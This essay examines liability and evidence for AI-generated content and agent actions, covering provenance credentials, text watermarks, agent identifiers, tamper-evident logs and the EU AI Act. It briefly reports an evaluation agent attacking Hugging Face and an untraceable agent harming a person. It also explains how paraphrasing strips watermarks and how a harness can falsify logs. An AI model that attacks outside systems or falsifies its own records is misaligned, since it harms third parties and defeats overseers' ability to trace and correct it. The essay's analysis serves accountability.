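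The committee held this draft in reserve and in August 2025 published a different proposal, Rule 707, for public comment. When a party offers a machine's analysis without an expert witness, Rule 707 would require the analysis to be as reliable as expert testimony. It could keep out a dubious score from a voice-clone detector, but it wouldn't settle who has to prove that the voicemail is real. Rule 707 can't take effect before December 2027, so federal judges still apply the existing Rule 901.

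Judges can be firm with bare denials. In 2023 the family of Walter Huang, who had died in a Tesla while Autopilot was on, wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements attributed to him on the system's safety. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the statements were real, arguing that Musk was a frequent target of deepfakes. Judge Evette Pennypacker, of a California state court, called this "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath. She reasoned that famous people could otherwise avoid responsibility for what they had really said. Lying under oath is a crime, so a false denial is riskier in testimony than at a press conference.

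A claim of AI fabrication should help defendants most in criminal trials, where the standard of proof is higher. The 83% probability of guilt in the example of the threatening email would be enough for a civil claim but not for a criminal conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

### Does this punish careful people?

Critics could object that some of these rules hold people liable for things they could not have prevented. Aesthetify lost even though it had hired a contractor and supplied accurate texts. A small business usually can't inspect the model inside the software it buys, and its contract may limit what it can recover from the supplier. If careful users are as liable as careless ones, some will see little reason to be careful, and others will avoid useful tools.

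Most of the rules described here are milder than this objection suggests. California still lets a user defend a negligence claim by showing that they took care. Aesthetify had to stop making the false statements and pay the costs of the case and €260 towards the warning letter, but it did not have to pay damages. The EU's directive is strict mainly towards manufacturers, who can test their products, buy insurance and include the cost in the price.

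If a business that wasn't careless doesn't pay, the victim usually bears the loss. Moffatt had no control over how Air Canada's chatbot worked, and the airline had chosen to use it. Employers have long paid for mistakes their staff make at work, even if they chose and supervised them well. A judge can order a careful company to pay without implying that it behaved badly.

This reply is less convincing for individuals. A person who runs an AI agent at home may have no insurance and no customers to share the cost, and an order to pay $100,000 for something unforeseeable could ruin them. Negligence seems a fairer standard for them, and AB 316 leaves it in place. But a careful user may still have to convince a jury that they were careful. Baker Botts advises organisations to keep test results, monitoring logs and evidence of human oversight, which few home users will have.

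## Can records show who wrote or did what?

A user who was careful and has to convince a jury of it needs evidence from before the dispute, and so does a victim who wants to prove that somebody was careless. A *provenance record* is data showing where content or an action came from and who or what changed it.

An email from Ruth's account called the pianist Tom a talentless drunk. Tom might want a record showing whether anyone used AI, which account or agent sent the email, what Ruth had told the software to do, and who approved the message before it went out. If he learned only that a language model had worded the email, he still wouldn't know whether Ruth had asked for an insult.

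| Tool | Was AI used? | Which account or agent acted? | What was it told? | Who approved the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content credentials | Yes, if the software attached one and nobody removed it | The company or device that signed, seldom a person | Rarely | Only if someone signs a statement of approval |
| Watermark | Yes, if a detector finds it | At most, whose model it was | No | No |
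| Agent identifier | Only that an agent acted | Yes, and who operates it | No | No |
| Tamper-evident log | Yes, for the steps it covers | Yes | Yes, if it includes instructions | Which account approved, but not what the person understood |

### Signed content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to a photo, video or other file. This history is called a content credential, and it works as follows:

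1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a list of statements about the file, such as which device or model made it and what edits followed. The standard calls this list a *manifest*.
2. The software computes a *hash* of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and puts it in the manifest.
3. The software signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate links that key to a company or device.
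4. A viewer's software checks the signature and recomputes the hash to see whether the file is still the same.

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the statements since the holder of a particular key signed them. It doesn't show that they are true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains. Someone could point a signing camera at a screen showing an AI-generated picture and get a genuine credential for a misleading photograph. An attacker can also replace a manifest with one that contains different claims. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) adds that the standard lets software exclude parts of a file from the check, so someone could alter those parts without invalidating the signature.

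The signing itself can fail, as it did with Nikon's Z6 III camera. In 2025 somebody found a flaw that let people combine an inauthentic image with a real photo and still get a valid signature, according to the Wikipedia article *Content Credentials*. Nikon revoked its certificates and had not restored the service by early 2026, according to SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026*.

A sound credential from a camera would make it much harder for a speaker to call a real recording AI-generated, but very few images have one. In mid-2026 the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets standards for news metadata, found credentials in only 15 of 6,845 sampled images, or 0.22%, according to its *C2PA content credentials*. If genuine photos carry credentials at that rate and fakes never do, an observer who thinks a photo is 50% likely to be genuine should lower that estimate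 only to 49.9% after finding no credential.

Credentials also tend to disappear when people post a file. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a credential and posted it on eight platforms, all of which removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

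Platforms can still read a credential during the upload and add their own label, but they do this inconsistently. *Tech platforms fail to label AI content*, by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, describes a test in autumn 2025 in which Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of them (33%). A second Indicator audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 items in early 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

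Some of these failures occur because companies label AI content and check for those labels in different ways. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, Meta's generator used an older kind of metadata tag, while OpenAI and Google used two different versions of C2PA manifests. Instagram seemed to check only for the older tag and LinkedIn only for the manifest. Companies could fix this fairly easily, but they can't attach a credential to a recording that somebody has already made on an ordinary phone.

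### Statistical watermarks

A watermark is a signal inside the content, so it survives when a platform removes the metadata. In text, the signal is statistical. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word. In one simple scheme, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half at each step, and the model slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green words. A person who doesn't know the key will use about as many green words as red.

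Suppose 65% of the words in a watermarked text are green. A 200-word text would then have 130 green words instead of the expected 100, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. A 20-word message would have 13 instead of 10, which would happen by chance about 13% of the time, so a two-line insult is too short to test.

Google's SynthID-Text uses a more elaborate method. It gives candidate words secret scores and has them compete in several rounds of a tournament. *Watermarking* (2026) reports that in an evaluation on about 20 million live Gemini answers, user feedback showed no significant loss of quality. The evaluation also found that editing weakens the signal, which is stronger in longer texts and where the model has more freedom to choose its words.

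Rewriting is the main weakness of watermarks. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested three watermarking schemes on texts in which a detector had found the watermark. A single paraphrase removed it from every text in two of the schemes, and from 58 of 59 texts with SynthID. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reported better detection, using detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. After one paraphrase, a standard detector caught 42% of watermarked texts and an improved one caught 84%. After eight paraphrases, they caught 24% and 64%. The two studies used different detectors, which may explain part of the difference in results.

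The SynthID set-up in the forensic study performed badly even before anyone rewrote the text. It found the watermark in only 20% of marked texts and wrongly found one in 5.4% of unmarked texts. Suppose Tom thinks it equally likely that Ruth or a model with this watermark wrote a long email. Finding the mark would raise the probability that the model wrote it to 79%, but finding nothing would lower it only to 46%. The study used an open-source version, so Google's own may do better. But *TextSeal* (2026) points out that the trained detector proposed for SynthID-Text doesn't guarantee a limit on the rate of false accusations, while a simple statistical test can.

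A watermark can show that an AI produced something, but its absence does not show that a person did. The text may be too short for a watermark to be detected, or somebody may have rewritten it. People can also download a model and run it without a watermark.

Finding a watermark doesn't confirm an excuse either. ContentGrip's *EU AI Act made your agency's AI review process a legal question* notes that a watermark from Anthropic's Claude shows that Claude processed a text, not that Claude wrote it. Ruth could have a model polish her own insult and then present the watermark as proof that the AI wrote it, just as she could with an AI-text detector's result.

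Tom would also need access to a detector for the right watermark. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detection tools from 13 companies whose products generate images, video or audio. Seven companies appeared to have none, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Only one of the available tools recognised all the test images from its own company's generator.

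### Identifiers that tie an agent to an operator

Credentials and watermarks seldom lead to a named person, and Shambaugh could not find out who ran MJ Rathbun. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that this difficulty is general because the victim can see what an agent did, but not which company's model it used or which session or customer account was behind it.

Even large companies can have trouble tracing an act to its source. An agent from an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack and began reconstructing what had happened. OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its evaluation. Nobody knew where the attack came from until the two investigations connected.

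An agent identifier would work like a car's number plate. The operator proves their identity to an issuer, such as the company that supplies the model, and the issuer gives the agent a signed credential, which the agent presents whenever it sends a message or uses a website. If the agent causes harm, the victim takes the credential to the issuer, which looks up the operator. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that only authorised parties might see the operator's name, for example in a legal case. Everyone else might learn only that a real person is responsible.

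Under the European Commission's transparency guidelines, developers must design agents to disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). If MJ Rathbun had disclosed this, Shambaugh would have known whom to ask.

An operator who doesn't want to be found could remove the disclosure from free software running at home. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that, other things being equal, people who create AI agents will prefer the agents to be hard to trace back to them. Identifiers would therefore work best if websites refused agents without one, though this would also shut out people with good reasons to be anonymous. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether such schemes would be effective or practical on a large scale. An identifier also leads only to an account, which someone other than its owner may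 have been using.

### Tamper-evident logs

A log is a list of events in order, and it is the tool best suited to recording what somebody told the software to do. To make later changes visible, the software can link the entries in a *hash chain*:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is a function that turns any data into a short code, and h_i is the resulting hash. Each hash depends on its entry and the previous hash, and therefore indirectly on everything before it. The chain begins with a fixed value, h_0.

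Suppose Ruth used an AI program to draft an email to Tom. The program logged four entries, and Ruth later changed the third to blame the program for her own edit. The table uses invented four-character hashes, while hashes from SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64 characters.

| Entry | Original content | Original hash | Recalculated after Ruth's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt | Ruth's account asks for a firm email about missed rehearsals | 7c1e | 7c1e |
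| 2. Draft | The model writes "You have missed three rehearsals" | a940 | a940 |
| 3. Edit | Ruth's account adds "you talentless drunk" (changed to "The agent adds...") | 52bf | e08d |
| 4. Approval | Ruth's account sends the email | 19d6 | b377 |

Anyone who recalculates the hashes will now get e08d for entry 3, but the log still shows 52bf. If Ruth replaces 52bf with e08d, entry 3 passes but entry 4 fails, because the program calculated its hash, 19d6, from the old one. If she also replaces 19d6 with a recalculated hash, the entire chain passes, and nobody can detect the forgery from the log alone.

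Ruth would be caught if the program had automatically sent the last hash, 19d6, to the choir's treasurer that evening. She can't make the altered entries produce that hash, so the treasurer's copy would reveal a change anywhere in the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes such a log for AI agents, says that only a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere can expose a complete rewrite. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea, which is much older than AI agents, to Haber and Stornetta's work on digital timestamps.

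### What a perfect chain can miss

A hash chain protects only what the software wrote down. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the *harness*, the program that runs an agent and usually keeps its log. The researchers made one harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14. All 28 runs passed the hash-chain check, because nobody had changed the false records after the harness wrote them.

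Logs can also be incomplete when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one action at a time. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply without recording either the reply or the rejection. It lost information this way in 19 of 28 runs, and the logs still looked complete. Careful reading is a poor safeguard, because human readers noticed only 37% of the alterations researchers had made to another set of records, and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered records.

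A second record, which the researchers kept outside the harness's control, worked much better. It logged what passed between the harness and the model. By comparing the two records, the researchers detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined came with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that produced it.

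Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies the same principle to approvals. In an invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows that somebody clicked "confirm" in its chat window. But the firm's policy requires a permission from a separate server that names the recipient and the exact attachment. The email broke the policy because the server has no such permission on record, and the click shows only that something happened under a user's account.

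The same firm's agent log has valid signatures and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail server lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. Zhao rightly calls the case undecidable until another record shows who sent the fourth email. This means a person who can use an agent's account can still send an email and blame the agent.

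Logs don't record what a person intended. If Ruth tells her agent to "be frank with Tom", the log preserves those words but not what she hoped they would produce, so vague instructions like those in the cheating experiments would still be useful to her. Logs also don't include prompts typed elsewhere. Ruth could paste in an insult written by a chatbot on her phone, and the choir's log would show an ordinary edit. She could also write an instruction just to have it logged, such as "be polite", and give the real one by another route.

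### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these records compulsory, but its logging duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The duties on Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. That law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

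| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way | Providers (companies that supply the AI system) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
| Label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Build high-risk systems so that they can log events automatically | Providers | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
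| Keep those logs for at least six months, if they control them | Providers and deployers | The same dates as for logging |

The tests of social media labels in 2025 and early 2026 therefore took place before these duties applied. The grace period until December covered only providers (Morgan Lewis, *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*, 2026), so deployers have had to label their deepfakes since August.

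Deployers don't have to label text on matters of public interest if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. This exemption is sensible because readers mainly need to know who is responsible for the text, but it gives publishers a reason to claim reviews that hardly took place.

The logging duty in Article 12 of the EU AI Act is quite general. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Zhao objects that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them. A six-month retention period may also be too short. It would have covered the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email, but many lawsuits start after six months. Ruth's email agent would almost certainly not count as high-risk, so the Act wouldn't require her to keep a log.

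### Surveillance of workers

A log of every prompt would show an employer how often someone asked a basic question, changed their mind or complained about a manager. Workers who know this may use a chatbot on their phones instead of the approved software, which would leave the organisation with a worse record than before.

Organisations can limit the damage by logging only actions with real consequences, such as sending a message outside the company, and the instructions that led to them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the contents of each entry by default and lets its users disclose individual events, so an investigator could read Ruth's message to Tom without reading the rest of her correspondence. The software behind *aiAuthZ* can permanently erase the contents of old entries without breaking the chain, because it calculates the hashes from a coded summary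 of the contents.

Encrypting the log protects workers only if the employer can't decrypt it at will. But if each worker held the only key to their entries, a guilty worker could refuse to use it. A firm could divide the key between a manager and a staff representative, so that both must agree before anyone reads an entry. This would be slower, which is acceptable if people open the log only after a complaint.

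### Logs held by the party with most to hide

The people who run an AI system usually keep its log too. MJ Rathbun's operator had six days to edit any private messages before coming forward. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders still have to trust an organisation that runs its own tamper-evident log.

The best answer is to have someone independent of the operator hold evidence. The operator can regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, which learns nothing about the records' contents but can later prove it if somebody rewrites them. This doesn't reveal omissions, so for important actions somebody else should also keep a separate record, as the mail server did in Zhao's example. Model providers are natural candidates for keeping such records. Dai and colleagues found that one provider's stored copies matched their own ledger exactly. MJ Rathbun's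 operator had switched between providers, but an investigator with legal authority could perhaps have asked each provider for its part of the record.

A dishonest organisation might still lose its log on purpose to avoid blame. Zhao treats a missing approval record as a failure of record-keeping, not as proof that nobody approved the action, which is logically correct. But if missing records never count against the party who was supposed to keep them, that party has an incentive to lose them. It seems fair for a court to hold the gap against a company that had a duty to keep the log, but not against someone like Ruth, who had no such duty.

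### Blaming the last person to click

Records can also make it easier to create a moral crumple zone. If a log contains only outputs and approvals, the one human name in it will often belong to a junior employee who clicked "approve". One rule in the AI Act could have this effect. According to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, logs for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data must identify the people who verified the results. The logs don't have to record how long those people had to decide or what their managers had told them.

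Under the labelling rules, staff who follow their organisation's instructions don't count as separate deployers, so the duty to label stays with the organisation, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*.

Logs should record instructions and managers' decisions as well as the AI's outputs and staff clicks. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose recording approvals, exceptions to the rules and the reasons for them alongside technical events. They imagine a bank whose AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To find out why, the bank would need to know which version of the model was running, what standing instructions it had, who approved its release and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many organisations, this information is scattered across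 email threads and separate technical systems.

They also imagine a clinic where an AI drafts notes after each visit and some patients get follow-up care late. With only a log of clicks, the blame would fall on each doctor who accepted a poor draft. If the log also showed that doctors across the clinic accepted most drafts almost unchanged, the clinic's leaders would have to explain why they had relied on a review that wasn't happening.

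An approval entry should also show what the reviewer could see, how long the file was open and how many other files were waiting. For the Cigna doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, those details would have been evidence that responsibility lay with whoever designed the process. At Stanford, a log of decisions could have shown who chose the weights in the vaccine formula and, if the residents' council was right, who learned of the error and released the list anyway.
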